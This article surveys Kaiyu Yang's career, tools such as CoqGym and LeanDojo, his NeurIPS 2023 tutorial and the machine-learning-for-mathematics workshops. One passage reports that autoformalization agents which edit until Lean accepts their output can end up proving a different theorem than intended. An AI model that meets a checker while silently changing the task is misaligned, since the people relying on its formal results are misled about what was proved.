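# Kaiyu Yang's tutorials, workshops and open tools for machine learning in theorem proving

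## Who is Kaiyu Yang, and why was theorem proving hard for newcomers to enter?

Kaiyu Yang is a computer scientist who trains language models to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Since 2023 he has also tried to bring other researchers into the field. He co-taught a tutorial at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, helped run workshops, and released software and data for anyone to use. Most of the obstacles newcomers faced come from how proof software works, which is easier to explain with a small, complete proof.

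### Career

Yang studied computer science and mathematics at Tsinghua University and then took a doctorate in computer science at Princeton, according to Meta AI's page *Kaiyu Yang*. A third-party directory, The Org's *Kaiyu Yang*, adds a master's degree at the University of Michigan and dates the Princeton years to 2018–2022. His adviser, Jia Deng, works mainly on computer vision, and much of Yang's early research was in vision too. Five of the seven papers from 2019 to 2022 on his homepage, *Kaiyu Yang*, build or repair a dataset. One filters the labels for people in ImageNet, a large collection of images used to train vision systems. Another is CoqGym, his first paper on theorem proving listed there.

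From September 2022 to May 2024 he was a postdoctoral researcher at Caltech, where he worked with Yisong Yue and Swarat Chaudhuri. Both the NeurIPS tutorial and LeanDojo, his best-known toolkit, date from this period. He then joined Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), a research group at Meta, as a research scientist. While there he was first author of *Position* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2025), a position paper which argued that AI research on mathematics had relied heavily on training models on ordinary mathematical text, and that proof software offered a less explored route.

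Yang has left Meta, though Meta's page and his homepage still place him there. On March 12, 2026, MiroMind (2026), an AI company in Redwood City, California, announced that he had joined from FAIR as Lead Scientist of its Verifiable AI Lab. However, *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Ziran Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists Kaiyu Yang's affiliation as "Apodex". MiroMind's announcement does not mention Apodex, and how the two are related is unclear, so for late 2026 it is probably safest to call him only a former Meta researcher whom MiroMind hired that spring.

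### A formal proof, step by step

Mathematicians usually write proofs for other mathematicians, who fill in small gaps as they read. A formal proof is code in a precise logical language, with no gaps, so a program can check every step. People write formal proofs in a proof assistant, software that keeps track of what they have proved and what they still have to prove. The proof assistants relevant here are Lean, Isabelle and Coq (now called Rocq). Lean users also share a large library of formal mathematics, Mathlib, so they don't have to prove the basic facts of arithmetic again.

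Yang's favorite teaching example is the obvious fact that the greatest common divisor of a number and itself is that number, or gcd n n = n. It appears in his talks and in the *LeanDojo* paper (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023). Lean needs a definition of gcd first, and the example uses Euclid's algorithm. If the first number is 0, the answer is the second number. Otherwise, the algorithm divides the second number by the first and takes the gcd of the remainder and the first number. In Lean, a % b is the remainder of a divided by b.

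At the start Lean displays one assumption, that n is a natural number, and one goal, gcd n n = n. Assumptions and goal together make up the proof state. The user then types a tactic, a command that changes the state, ideally into something simpler. Five tactics finish the job:

| Tactic | What it does | What is left to prove |
|---|---|---|
| `cases n` | Treats zero separately from every larger number, written k + 1 | gcd 0 0 = 0, and gcd (k + 1) (k + 1) = k + 1 |
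| `unfold gcd` | Puts the definition in place of the name, which settles the zero case | gcd (k + 1) (k + 1) = k + 1 |
| `unfold gcd` | Does the same in the remaining case | gcd ((k + 1) % (k + 1)) (k + 1) = k + 1 |
| `rewrite mod_self` | Brings in a library fact, n % n = 0 | gcd 0 (k + 1) = k + 1 |
| `apply gcd_zero_left` | Brings in another fact, gcd 0 x = x | Nothing |

The first step is needed because the definition has two cases, and Lean cannot usefully unfold it until the case is settled. Unlike the other steps, the last two each cite an earlier result by name. Researchers call such results premises. One of them, `mod_self`, is in another file of the library, and nothing in the goal points to it, so the user has to know that it exists or search for it.

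### Easy to check, hard to find

To check this proof, Lean runs the five tactics, and its kernel, the small core program that determines whether a proof is valid, accepts or rejects the result. "Proofs can be checked easily," as Yang (2023) put it in *LeanDojo*, his NeurIPS talk on the paper. The kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

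Finding the five tactics is harder. A tactic can take arguments, and users can combine tactics or define new ones, so there is no finite list to choose from. A program that considered only ten candidates at each step of a nine-step proof, about the average length in CoqGym, would face a billion possible sequences. Premises make the search harder still. Yang and his LeanDojo co-authors counted about 128,000 of them in their data. After they excluded premises that a given theorem could not use, because they came later or were in a file that was not imported, an average of 33,000 remained.

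A short statement can also need a very long proof. Li and colleagues worked on proofs that small programs meet their specifications. The successful proofs averaged between 130 and 167 lines, depending on the problem set, and the longest was 680 lines. Their worked example is a function that finds the one unrepeated number in a list. Its correctness proof needs several intermediate lemmas, none of which is apparent from the specification.

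Older automatic provers do not use tactics. They translate the assumptions and the negation of the theorem into long lists of elementary logical clauses, then combine clauses until a contradiction appears. In *Theorem Proving via Machine Learning*, a 2023 talk to Lean users, Yang acknowledged that this method had some real successes, such as the computer solution of the Robbins conjecture in algebra, but judged it intractable for most theorems in mathematics. His example was the formula for 1 + 2 + ⋯ + n. A student proves it by induction in a few lines, while a clause-based prover does not use induction and has to search an enormous space of combinations. Proof assistants keep the high-level ideas, but a person has to supply every tactic, which Yang's slide called "labor-intensive."

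A machine learning model reads the proof state and suggests a tactic, the proof assistant runs it, and the model receives the new state. At the fourth step above, a model might suggest `rewrite mod_self`, or it might suggest unfolding the definition once more, which would not help. A wrong suggestion only wastes computing time, because the kernel rejects a bad proof however fluent it looks. A model can therefore guess thousands of times without a human having to grade the guesses. Li and colleagues cite several systems from 2025 that reached olympiad level in formal mathematics with this approach.

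### CoqGym, a first attempt in 2019

Yang first tried to open this problem to other machine-learning researchers early in his doctorate. In *Learning to Prove Theorems via Interacting with Proof Assistants*, Yang and Deng (2019) criticized earlier systems for training on a few thousand theorems at most, too few for deep learning, and for choosing tactics from a fixed list, which meant they could never produce a tactic they had not seen.

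CoqGym addressed the first complaint. It collects 70,856 human-written proofs from 123 open-source Coq projects, covering pure mathematics, hardware and programming languages. Yang and Deng put each project entirely into either the training set or the test set, so that no test proof came from a project the model had trained on. They also cut long proofs into shorter ones to get more than 400,000 extra training examples of one to four steps.

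The other half of CoqGym is an environment in which a model receives a goal, sends a tactic, and gets back any new goals that result. Building this in 2019 took substantial engineering because Coq had no standard way for outside programs to reach its internal data. Yang and Deng had to modify Coq, but they left its proof-checking core unchanged so that their changes would give no reason to doubt the results.

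To address the second complaint, they trained ASTactic, a model that builds each tactic piece by piece from a grammar. It proved 12.2% of the test theorems, compared with 4.9% for Coq's own automatic tactics. Combined with conventional automatic provers, it proved 30.0%. These scores are low by later standards, but they gave other groups a number to beat on a public test.

CoqGym made theorem proving easier for newcomers to enter, but obstacles remained. In their installation guide, Yang and Deng have users build Coq, two additional tools and then the Coq projects themselves, though they also offer already extracted proofs and a packaged version that runs in Docker. CoqGym also covered only Coq, and Lean, the proof assistant popular among mathematicians by 2023, needed its own tools.

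### The barriers in 2023

A machine-learning researcher who became curious about theorem proving in 2023 first had to learn to use a proof assistant. The tutorial abstract on NeurIPS's page *Machine Learning for Theorem Proving* attributes the field's entry barriers "primarily" to "the steep learning curve for proof assistants." As the gcd example suggests, a beginner has to learn an unfamiliar kind of programming language, a second language of tactics on top of it, and the names of many library facts. Lean 4 also could not run code written for Lean 3, and the community finished moving Mathlib to Lean 4 only in 2023, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). Someone who started that year would have found much of the code and many of the examples written for Lean 3, which was being replaced.

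Researchers also had to connect a model to the software. To train a model to suggest tactics, a researcher needs examples that pair a proof state with the tactic a person chose there. The tactics are in the source files, but the states exist only while Lean runs the proof, so someone has to run it and record them. Lean could export states and tactics, but not the full name of each premise or the location of its definition, so Yang and his co-authors modified Lean to get that information.

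Testing a trained model was no easier. The LeanDojo paper reports that an existing tool for interacting with Lean rejected 21.1% of correct proofs. This seems to me the most damaging problem on the list, though it sounds minor.

When a model failed to prove a theorem, researchers could not tell whether the model or the tool was at fault, and the resulting scores were too low. Lean's tooling has since become much better, and by 2026 outside programs could read proof states through a standard interface.

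Researchers who got past all this still had no open-source prover based on large language models to build on, as far as Yang and his co-authors knew. The existing provers had all used private data for pretraining, the first broad phase of training. Some ran on custom infrastructure that outsiders could not reproduce without the code, and the computation could take thousands of GPU days, far beyond the resources of most university groups. Data was also scarce. Yang estimated that Mathlib contained about 100,000 human-written proofs, which is few for a language model.

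Yang and his collaborators described these barriers while launching a toolkit and a tutorial meant to remove them, so they had some reason to make the situation look bad. Their own survey of related work lists earlier datasets and interaction tools for Coq, Isabelle, HOL Light and Lean, including CoqGym, as well as MiniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition-style problems. Outsiders still lacked a complete modern prover that they could download, retrain and try to improve. In 2019, Yang and Deng's two complaints had been small datasets and rigid models. The cost of computing became a barrier later, once the field moved to large language models.

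Yang tried to lower these barriers through teaching, meetings and shared tools. His NeurIPS tutorial with Emily First and Albert Jiang was meant to ease the learning curve for people who knew machine learning but not proof assistants. LeanDojo was meant to address the unreliable interfaces, the private code and the cost. Meetings such as the MATH-AI workshops at NeurIPS gave newcomers a place to present work and meet others in the field, though they could do little about those barriers directly. The teaching also depended on the tools. According to its abstract, the tutorial would use new open-source interfaces so that researchers didn't have to learn the internals of a proof assistant.

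## What did the NeurIPS 2023 tutorial teach?

Yang, Albert Jiang and Emily First taught "Machine Learning for Theorem Proving" at NeurIPS on December 11, 2023. They spoke for two hours, and a half-hour panel followed. Yang covered the fundamentals, Jiang covered the use of ordinary mathematical writing, and First covered software verification. Jiang was then a doctoral student at Cambridge, and First was a postdoc at the University of California, San Diego.

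Zhangir Azerbayev of Princeton moderated the panel. NeurIPS's *2023 Tutorials* (2023) lists the other panelists as Anima Anandkumar, Noah Goodman, Alex Sanchez-Stern, Dawn Song and Sean Welleck. Some of them had collaborated with the speakers. Anandkumar co-authored LeanDojo, Welleck had written a paper with Jiang, and Sanchez-Stern had written one with First.

Ten days before the tutorial, Azerbayev (2023) started a thread on the Lean community's forum, *ML for Theorem Proving Tutorial*, asking for questions to put to the panel. Yang wrote in the thread that the talks would be "pretty focused on machine learning for proving theorems in ITP" (interactive theorem provers, also called proof assistants). He expected the panel to also cover informal mathematical reasoning and code generation.

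The forum's questions were fairly skeptical. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician, wrote that ChatGPT had changed nothing in mathematics beyond school level and asked when it would. Patrick Massot wanted to know how real users could try these methods instead of watching demos they couldn't reproduce. Yang pointed him to LLMStep and LeanInfer, two tools that ran models inside Lean. Jeremy Avigad worried that benchmarks drove the research but did not measure whether mathematicians could install a tool or use it on their own problems. He half-seriously preferred an annual vote by Lean users. Jason Rute asked whether specialist work on theorem proving had much value, or whether general progress in AI would solve its problems anyway.

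### From a proof state to a proof

Yang began with two weaknesses of language models. The models did well at school mathematics, with GPT-4 at the 89th percentile on the SAT math test, but long informal proofs are hard to check, even for people. The models also wrote code that passed a few tests but could still be wrong, for instance on untested negative inputs. Yang proposed that a model should write the code, a formal specification of what the code must do, and a formal proof that the code meets the specification.

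He then built a simple prover around one theorem: for all natural numbers a, b and c, a + b + c = a + c + b. The model's first tactic, `intro a b c`, gives names to three arbitrary numbers, which removes the "for all" and leaves only the equation to prove. The model now proposes several tactics for the new state:

- `rw [Nat.add_right_comm]` cites a library fact that lets Lean swap the last two terms of the sum. The left side becomes a + c + b, both sides match, and the proof is complete.
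- `norm_cast` simplifies conversions between different types of number. There are none here, so it doesn't help.
- `apply Nat.rec` starts a proof by induction, a much longer route.

The program tries each suggestion in Lean and keeps a tree of the resulting states. It could follow one branch as far as possible before backing up (depth-first search), or try every one-step proof, then every two-step proof, and so on (breadth-first search). Yang spent more time on best-first search, which always continues from the most promising state found so far.

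The program ranks each state by adding up the model's scores for the tactics that led to it. In Yang's illustration, a tactic with score −0.1 followed by one with score −0.05 leads to a state with score −0.15. The scores are typically logarithms of probabilities, as in the formula in Welleck's (2023) tutorial, *Neural theorem proving*. A score of −0.1 then corresponds to a probability of about 90%, and −0.05 to about 95%. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the model gives the two-step path a probability of about 86%. If every other unexplored state scores below −0.15, the program continues from this one.

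The method is simple, and Yang noted that many provers used it, but it is biased against long proofs. Each step adds a negative number to the score, so a correct long proof can rank below a hopeless short one. Yang also described HyperTree Proof Search, which borrows from game-playing programs. It records how often it has visited each state and revises its estimate of how promising that state is.

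### Finding premises, and doing without search

The proof in the addition example is short because the model uses the right library fact, `add_right_comm`. LeanDojo's *Getting Started* guide proves the same equation without it, in three rewrites. One regroups the left side as a + (b + c), another swaps b and c, and the last regroups the right side to match. In a harder proof, a missing fact can add far more than two steps. Yang therefore suggested improving the simple prover with premise selection, the choice of useful lemmas and definitions from a large library. The other improvement Yang suggested was better search.

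Yang showed two ways to select premises for a proof. Magnushammer uses a neural network to choose the premises, then passes them to a conventional automatic prover. ReProver, which Yang and his co-authors released with LeanDojo, retrieves premises that the theorem is allowed to use and adds them to the model's input alongside the proof state. Retrieval raised ReProver's success rate by three to four percentage points on two test sets.

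Yang also asked whether search was necessary, and gave Baldur, by First and co-authors, as a counterexample. Baldur writes an entire Isabelle proof at once. If Isabelle rejects the proof, another model receives the theorem, the failed proof and the error message, and writes a corrected version. First and her co-authors trained this repair model on the proof-writing model's mistakes. With models of 6 billion and 62 billion parameters, Baldur reached state-of-the-art results without a search tree.

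Later work has largely followed Baldur in working on whole proofs rather than one tactic at a time. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a tactic-by-tactic prover that succeeded on about 77% of theorems overall but only about 20% of those whose human proofs ran past ten lines. The paper's own system, for Rocq, edits whole proofs and lets the model search the project for lemmas itself, because a fixed retrieval method can miss a lemma the proof needs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) went further by giving an ordinary coding agent a whole lemma to prove, with no premise selector or tactic-level search. The agent had up to thirty attempts, each checked by Rocq.

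The tutorial's material on proof states is still useful. When a proof fails, for example, RAIN shows the model the goals and assumptions just before the failing step, which Rocq's command-line error messages leave out. The tutorial's methods for choosing one tactic at a time are more dated.

### Jiang on informal mathematics

Jiang compared theorem proving to the board game Go. The goal to be proved is like a board position, a tactic is like a move, and the program gets a reward of 1 for a finished proof and 0 for failure. But mathematicians have also written a huge amount in ordinary language, which Jiang argued provers were wasting. Welleck put the amount of Lean at about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with more than 6 trillion for general text.

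One way to use informal mathematics is to train on it. Jiang described OpenWebMath, a public collection of mathematical web pages, and Llemma, an open model trained partly on that collection. Llemma was an open counterpart to Google's Minerva, whose model and training data were closed.

Another way is autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. Jiang likened it to turning "Good day" into "Bonjour." He reported a test in which researchers checked 150 translated statements by hand and found 25% correct. The translations were still useful as extra training data for provers.

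Proofs are harder to translate than statements because people skip steps that a proof assistant needs. Draft, Sketch, and Prove, which Jiang developed with Welleck and others, deals with this in three stages. First, a person or a language model writes an informal proof. A language model then turns this into a formal sketch, which states the main intermediate claims but leaves their proofs blank. The sketch also copies lines of the informal proof as comments to keep the two aligned. Finally, Sledgehammer, Isabelle's conventional automatic prover, tries to fill each blank.

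Welleck's slides use a problem from the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for a proof that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is always in lowest terms. An informal proof could use Euclid's algorithm:

- 21n + 4 = (14n + 3) + (7n + 1)
- 14n + 3 = 2(7n + 1) + 1

Any number that divides both 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 must divide 7n + 1, and therefore 1. A sketch could state each of these facts as a separate claim, small enough for Sledgehammer to prove. The language model provides the idea, and Sledgehammer does the routine algebra.

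The 25% figure is out of date. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested translations of 227 statements from university textbooks, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. GPT-5.2 passed 83% of the translations by each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but only 21% of its own. The true rate for the newer models may be higher, because reviewers later attributed only 4 of 54 rejections to translation errors. However, one of the reviewers was Claude Opus 5.5 itself, although Zhang and colleagues had checked the review method against human judgments of another system. The statements and graders also differ from those in Jiang's test, so the two percentages show the direction of progress better than its size.

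### "No room for the model to hallucinate"

The NeurIPS abstract describes theorem proving as code generation with "no room for the model to hallucinate." Yang's slides make the same point more briefly. The published paper on *Lean Copilot*, a later tool from Yang and collaborators, also uses the phrase "room for hallucination."

For a fixed theorem, the claim is nearly right, since the proof assistant rejects faulty proofs. But the checker is itself software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that could have let a malicious program get a false theorem past the kernel (Lean, 2026).

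The claim fails when a model also writes the theorem, because Lean cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended. Jiang acknowledged this under the heading "Drawback" on the slide with his 25% figure, writing that "we don't automatically know which translations are right." A mistranslated statement may be easier to prove than the intended one. Yang's proposal for verified code has the same problem. If the model writes the specification as well as the code and the proof, the proof can be valid even if the program doesn't do what the user intended.

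Feedback from Lean doesn't solve this problem and can hide it, because an agent that keeps editing until Lean reports no errors may end up with a valid statement of a different theorem. Zhang and colleagues built an agent that revised its translations using Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 87.2% of its statements, but only 57.7% also passed the test of meaning. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the statements that passed only Lean's check contained real errors.

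Published research has the same problem. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's collection of AI-written mathematics. One manuscript requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape built from points, edges and triangles, but its Lean version omits the requirement. OpenAI's documentation acknowledges the omission. Qiu and colleagues also gave six models 197 formal statements or definitions from real Lean projects and asked whether each matched its source. The best model was right 82.7% of the time. AI review therefore helps, but anyone relying on a formal theorem still has to read its statement, and often the definitions it uses.

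### First on proving software correct

First's part of the tutorial made the case for verification with a familiar example, proving that reversing a list does not change its length. In Coq, the programmer writes the reversal function, states the claim as a theorem, and proves it by induction on the list. The proof needs a helper lemma that the length of two joined lists is the sum of their lengths. CoqHammer, a conventional automatic tool for Coq, cannot perform induction, which is one reason First thought machine learning would complement it.

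Proving real software correct is much harder. She cited CompCert, a verified C compiler whose early correctness proof was about eight times as long as the code and took three person-years. The operating-system kernel seL4 took eleven person-years. The effort had a benefit: when researchers tested C compilers on random programs in a 2011 study, their tool found bugs in every compiler except CompCert. Still, virtually all software ships without such a proof.

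Machine learning succeeded "at most 30% of the time" on proofs of software correctness, according to First's slides in the NeurIPS materials. The slides also raised the possibility that models were finding only the easy proofs. One remedy was to train many different models, since different models prove different theorems, and use Coq to identify any proof that worked.

On the forum, Sanchez-Stern had put the best rate on projects like CompCert at around 20% and said that tools would become really useful at something closer to 60%. Recent systems have passed that mark on several tests:

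| System | Year | Test | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PALM | 2024 | 10,842 theorems from CoqGym | 40.4% |
| Rango | 2025 | 10,396 theorems from CoqStoq, another Coq benchmark | 32.0% |
| AutoReal-Prover | 2026 | 660 theorems from seL4 | 51.7% |
| RAIN | 2026 | A sample from CoqStoq | 90.3% |
| Aria | 2026 | 4,257 lemmas from Iris | 100% |

Kan and colleagues compiled the PALM and Rango results, and built Aria. Iris is a framework for reasoning about programs that run several tasks at once and share memory, and proving a single lemma in it can take an expert days. The AutoReal-Prover result comes from *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), which used a small 7-billion-parameter model that can run locally, with up to 256 attempts per theorem.

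The tests differ, so the table is not a ranking. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data, a problem the forum had discussed at length in 2023. Iris has been public for years, so an agent could partly be reproducing memorized proofs. Memorization is unlikely to explain everything, though, because RAIN still proved more than 90% of the theorems when Zhou and colleagues tested it on a project published after its language model's release.

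Repeated attempts with feedback seem to matter a lot. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) gave six freely downloadable models one attempt at each theorem, and the best model proved 12% of them. Many failures were cut-off answers or syntax errors, which an agent could have tried to fix if it had seen Coq's response.

These results largely answer Rute's question. Aria runs on Claude Code, a general coding tool. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, described a general-purpose AI that translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved the new code correct. Neither system had special training for theorem proving, but both still depended on proof assistants and libraries that specialists had built.

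First's other concern was maintenance, because changes to a program can break proofs that used to work. In one case she described, a change to a dependency required changes to more than ten lemmas and definitions. Five proofs broke, and the person working on them managed to fix only one. First presented PRISM, a dataset of old and repaired proofs that researchers could use to train models to repair proofs. The success rates in the table come mostly from fixed projects, so they give little evidence of how well current systems would handle years of changes.

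### Materials and later tutorials

The tutorial came with two demos. One showed a language model suggesting tactics inside Lean. The other was a notebook, a document of explanations and runnable code, in which a model learns to generate tactics and a search program combines them into proofs. The speakers also listed tools for Isabelle, Coq, Lean and HOL Light, including CoqGym and Jiang's PISA, which lets programs interact with Isabelle. *Lean Copilot* gives Lean users three commands that closely follow Yang's lesson: `suggest_tactics`, `search_proof` and `select_premises`.

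Yang posted the slides and demos on December 19, 2023, and a reader soon found that the link to the training notebook didn't work. Yang replied within minutes that he was fixing it. The video became public on January 20, 2024. There is little evidence of how the audience reacted. Sanchez-Stern called the event "Good!" on the forum, but he had been on the panel. The tutorial was at least a place to send beginners. Two days before the event, Fernandes (2023) asked the forum for an introduction to the field in *Current approach documentation request*, and Rute mentioned the tutorial first.

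Earlier that year, Welleck had taught a tutorial at IJCAI, another AI conference, that covered much of the same ground, including best-first search, Baldur, and Draft, Sketch, and Prove. *A tutorial on neural theorem proving* (Welleck, 2023) provides eight notebooks that take the reader from collecting data to building a working suggestion tool, so it may have been the better choice for a beginner who wanted to learn by coding. The NeurIPS tutorial added the panel and a long treatment of software verification. Welleck created *llmstep* (2023) for his tutorial and trained its model on LeanDojo data, and the NeurIPS speakers then included it in their own list of tools.

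By 2026, theorem proving had a firmer place at machine-learning conferences. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Tutorials*, Vernade and White (2026) explain that they asked the community for ideas and reduced the 118 suggestions to six topics, including theorem proving and Lean. Two of the ten tutorials they chose were on theorem proving, and Frieder and Vonderlind (2026) taught one of them, *Evaluating and Training LLMs for Math Copilots and Theorem Proving*.

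In 2023, Yang, Jiang and First had to persuade researchers that models could learn to write formal proofs. The abstract for ICML's *Proving Theorems with Lean and Machine Learning* instead assumes that AI agents can write mathematics, but warns that "we can't trust them yet." It also says that machine-learning researchers will learn Lean and Mathlib so they can check proofs about their own field.

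## Which workshops did Yang help to organise, and what happened at them?

Yang and Jiang also helped run the third MATH-AI workshop, held at the conference where they taught the tutorial. Conference workshops are usually one-day meetings with invited talks, short papers and time for people to meet. The MATH-AI series covers every kind of mathematical reasoning, from school arithmetic to formal proof. Yang was certainly an organizer in 2023 and very probably one in 2025. The evidence for 2024 and 2026 is too thin to credit him with a role. ICML hosts a separate series with a similar name, the AI for Math Workshop, but there is no evidence that he organized it.

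### Yang's role, year by year

MATH-AI began before Yang was involved. According to its 2024 home page, the series started with a 2021 workshop at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. NeurIPS's *MATH-AI* page for the second workshop, in 2022, lists six organizers, including Pan Lu and Sean Welleck but not Yang.

| Year | Workshop | Papers | Yang's documented role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2nd | Not counted | Not an organizer |
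| 2023 | 3rd | At least 33 | One of seven organizers |
| 2024 | 4th, Vancouver | 69 | None found |
| 2025 | 5th, San Diego | 153 | Posted the call for papers, sought sponsors, reviewed |
| 2026 | 6th | Not counted | None found |

The seven organizers of the 2023 *MATH-AI* workshop at NeurIPS were Zhenwen Liang, Albert Jiang, Katie Collins, Pan Lu, Kaiyu Yang, Sean Welleck and James McClelland. The workshop's NeurIPS page gives only their names, so it is unclear who chose the speakers or handled the reviewing.

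Yang almost certainly helped organize the fifth MATH-AI workshop, at NeurIPS 2025. The best evidence is his July 23 post on the Lean community's forum, *MATH-AI workshop @ NeurIPS 2025* (Yang, 2025), in which he announced the workshop and wrote, "We're calling for 4-page non-archival workshop papers." He also asked for sponsors to fund travel grants and a best paper award, and told them to message him directly. On his homepage, Yang calls himself a co-organizer of workshops and tutorials.

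No official list of organizers has been found for 2024, 2025 or 2026. The only clues for 2024 are partial: Alex Gu opened the workshop (Gu, 2024, *Opening Remarks*), and Swaroop Mishra, an organizer in 2022, moderated the panel (Song, Avigad and colleagues, 2024, *Panel*). Organizers often do these jobs. Gu had co-authored LeanDojo with Yang, but that does not show that Yang was an organizer that year.

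The sixth MATH-AI workshop had probably not taken place by December 5, 2026, but its date and city are unconfirmed. NeurIPS has spread its 2026 workshops across more than one city. The call for *AI-Native Academia @ NeurIPS 2026* (2026) gives December 12–13 in Atlanta, while *NeurIPS 2026 Workshop on AI for Meta-Science* (Causality Workbench, 2026) advertised a workshop in Paris.

### How a MATH-AI workshop works

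Authors submit a paper of up to four pages. MATH-AI's *Call for Papers* (2024) allows appendices of any length but says reviewers may not read them. Review is double-blind, meaning authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. In 2024, submissions were due by September 25 and authors had their decisions by October 9.

The workshop is non-archival, so accepted papers don't go into the conference's formal proceedings and authors can usually still publish them elsewhere. The 2024 rules also allowed papers that were under review or had recently appeared at another venue. Researchers could therefore get comments on unfinished work or show finished work to a more specialized audience.

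Yang presented a paper at the 2023 workshop with Peiyang Song, an undergraduate he mentored, and Anima Anandkumar. It was probably an early version of *Lean Copilot*, which the three published at a conference on neuro-symbolic systems in 2025.

People can also take part by reviewing papers, and Yang's 2025 post linked to a form where anyone could volunteer. MATH-AI's *Accepted Papers* (2024) lists more than 100 reviewers, and MATH-AI's *Accepted Papers* (2025) lists more than 200, including Yang. Song reviewed in both years. Students who review can see how other people judge papers in the field, probably some time before a main conference would ask them to review.

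Most authors present a poster and stand beside it to answer questions. MATH-AI's *Schedule* (2024) lists six half-hour invited talks and half an hour in total for contributed talks, shared by three of the 69 papers. The two poster sessions took up two and a half hours, including a coffee break. A newcomer with a poster could talk to specialists at length, but would reach fewer people than with a talk.

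The workshop also gave Lean users a reason to meet. In December 2024, Joseph (2024) asked on the Lean forum whether anyone going to NeurIPS wanted to have lunch and discuss research ideas. Harald Carlens replied that he would be there and would spend all day at the mathematics workshop. Jason Rute, who had asked some of the harder questions before the tutorial, pointed people to MATH-AI and its papers.

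Acceptance at MATH-AI is fairly weak evidence that a result is correct, and much weaker than a published replication. Reviewers have little time, and four pages leave little room for experimental details. The workshop does not require anyone to rerun the code or check that a formal theorem has the intended meaning. The field was also small enough in 2023 that organizers and authors overlapped. Of the 33 presentations that NeurIPS lists, nine had at least one organizer as a co-author. Such overlap is common at workshops and doesn't imply favoritism.

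### From language models to research agents

The 2023 program had much in common with the tutorial. It included Llemma and OpenWebMath, the open model and dataset that Jiang had described, as well as Magnushammer and llmstep. Other presentations covered topics further from proof assistants, such as how small neural networks learn arithmetic. NeurIPS lists at least 33 presentations, so the number of accepted papers may be higher.

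Formal proof has remained a minority interest at MATH-AI. Judging by their titles, about 10 of the 69 papers in 2024 and 20 of the 153 in 2025 dealt with formal proofs or formally verified software, around one in seven each year. Yang's invitation to Lean users in 2025, "Formal and informal are both welcome!", was accurate, but people who came for theorem proving would mostly meet researchers who trained models on ordinary mathematical text.

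The clearer change between 2024 and 2025 was in how researchers trained their models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training rewards the successful ones, appeared in three titles in 2024 and about 20 in 2025. Mathematics suits this method because programs can check many answers and proofs. Several 2025 papers questioned the method's results, including one titled "Limits of Generalization in RLVR" (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards).

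The problems had also become harder. The 2025 papers included IMProofBench, a benchmark of research-level proofs, and a system for winning gold at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Yang co-authored ProofOptimizer, which trains a model to shorten formal proofs while keeping them valid. It cut proof length by up to 87% on MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition-style problems. ProofOptimizer starts from proofs that models have already found but people struggle to read, whereas in 2023 the difficulty had been getting a model to find a proof at all. The workshop also accepted LeanDojo-v2, a successor to Yang's toolkit, and a paper on errors in formal benchmarks.

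Some invited speakers came from outside machine learning. Jeremy Avigad, who had worried before the tutorial that benchmarks were driving research, gave a talk and joined the panel in 2024. MATH-AI's *Schedule* for 2025 lists Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, and Max Tegmark of MIT, who spoke on "vericoding," the automatic writing of formally verified programs. Yang had proposed something similar in the tutorial two years earlier.

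The first 2025 panel included two people from funding organizations, Tom Kalil of Renaissance Philanthropy and Patrick Shafto of DARPA, the US defense research agency, as well as Tengyu Ma of Stanford and Jonathan Thomm of Harmonic, an AI company. Martin Vechev, Swarat Chaudhuri and Chi Jin were on a second panel, listed in NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion #2* (2025). Chaudhuri and Jin had both written papers with Yang.

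MATH-AI's guiding question in 2024 was how far machine learning models can "comprehend mathematics," and what uses might follow. The question in the abstract for the 2026 NeurIPS workshop, *MATH-AI*, is how AI agents can advance mathematical research while remaining "trustworthy partners for human mathematicians." The abstract describes agents that propose conjectures, search for relevant results, write formal proofs, check them and learn from the feedback. The tutorial's prover did only part of this, since a person had to give it the theorem.

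### The AI for Math Workshop at ICML

The AI for Math Workshop began at ICML in Vienna in July 2024 and was held again in Vancouver in 2025 and Seoul in 2026. It is a separate series from MATH-AI, although MATH-AI's 2024 home page lists the Vienna meeting under "Previous MATH-AI Workshops." MATH-AI counts its 2023 workshop as the third and its December 2024 workshop as the fourth, which leaves no number for the Vienna meeting.

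The two series do share some people. Xiaodan Liang, an organizer of the 2026 ICML workshop, also helped organize a 2021 NeurIPS workshop on mathematics education with Lu, Welleck and McClelland, according to NeurIPS. Yinya Huang is the primary organizer of the ICML series, according to her homepage. Yang is not on the full committee listed in ICML's *3rd AI for Math Workshop* (2026), although his tutorial partner Emily First was an invited speaker. He was an area chair at ICML in 2025, but that role covers reviewing for the main conference, not its workshops.

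By 2025 the ICML workshop was about as large as MATH-AI. It received 172 submissions and accepted 112 (65%), according to the organizers' call for sponsors, ICML (2026). Authors in 2025 could submit a paper of up to eight pages or a two-page abstract, whereas MATH-AI allowed four pages. Like MATH-AI, the workshop was non-archival.

Its main difference from MATH-AI is that it runs competitions. The organizers choose a problem, supply the data and fix the scoring, so a newcomer can start without first having to find a research question. There were three tracks in 2024, as ICML (2024) describes:

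- Translating mathematics into Lean, or from Lean back into ordinary language.
- Generating new theorems that shorten the proof of a given theorem.
- Solving optimization problems stated in words, such as how best to allocate limited resources.

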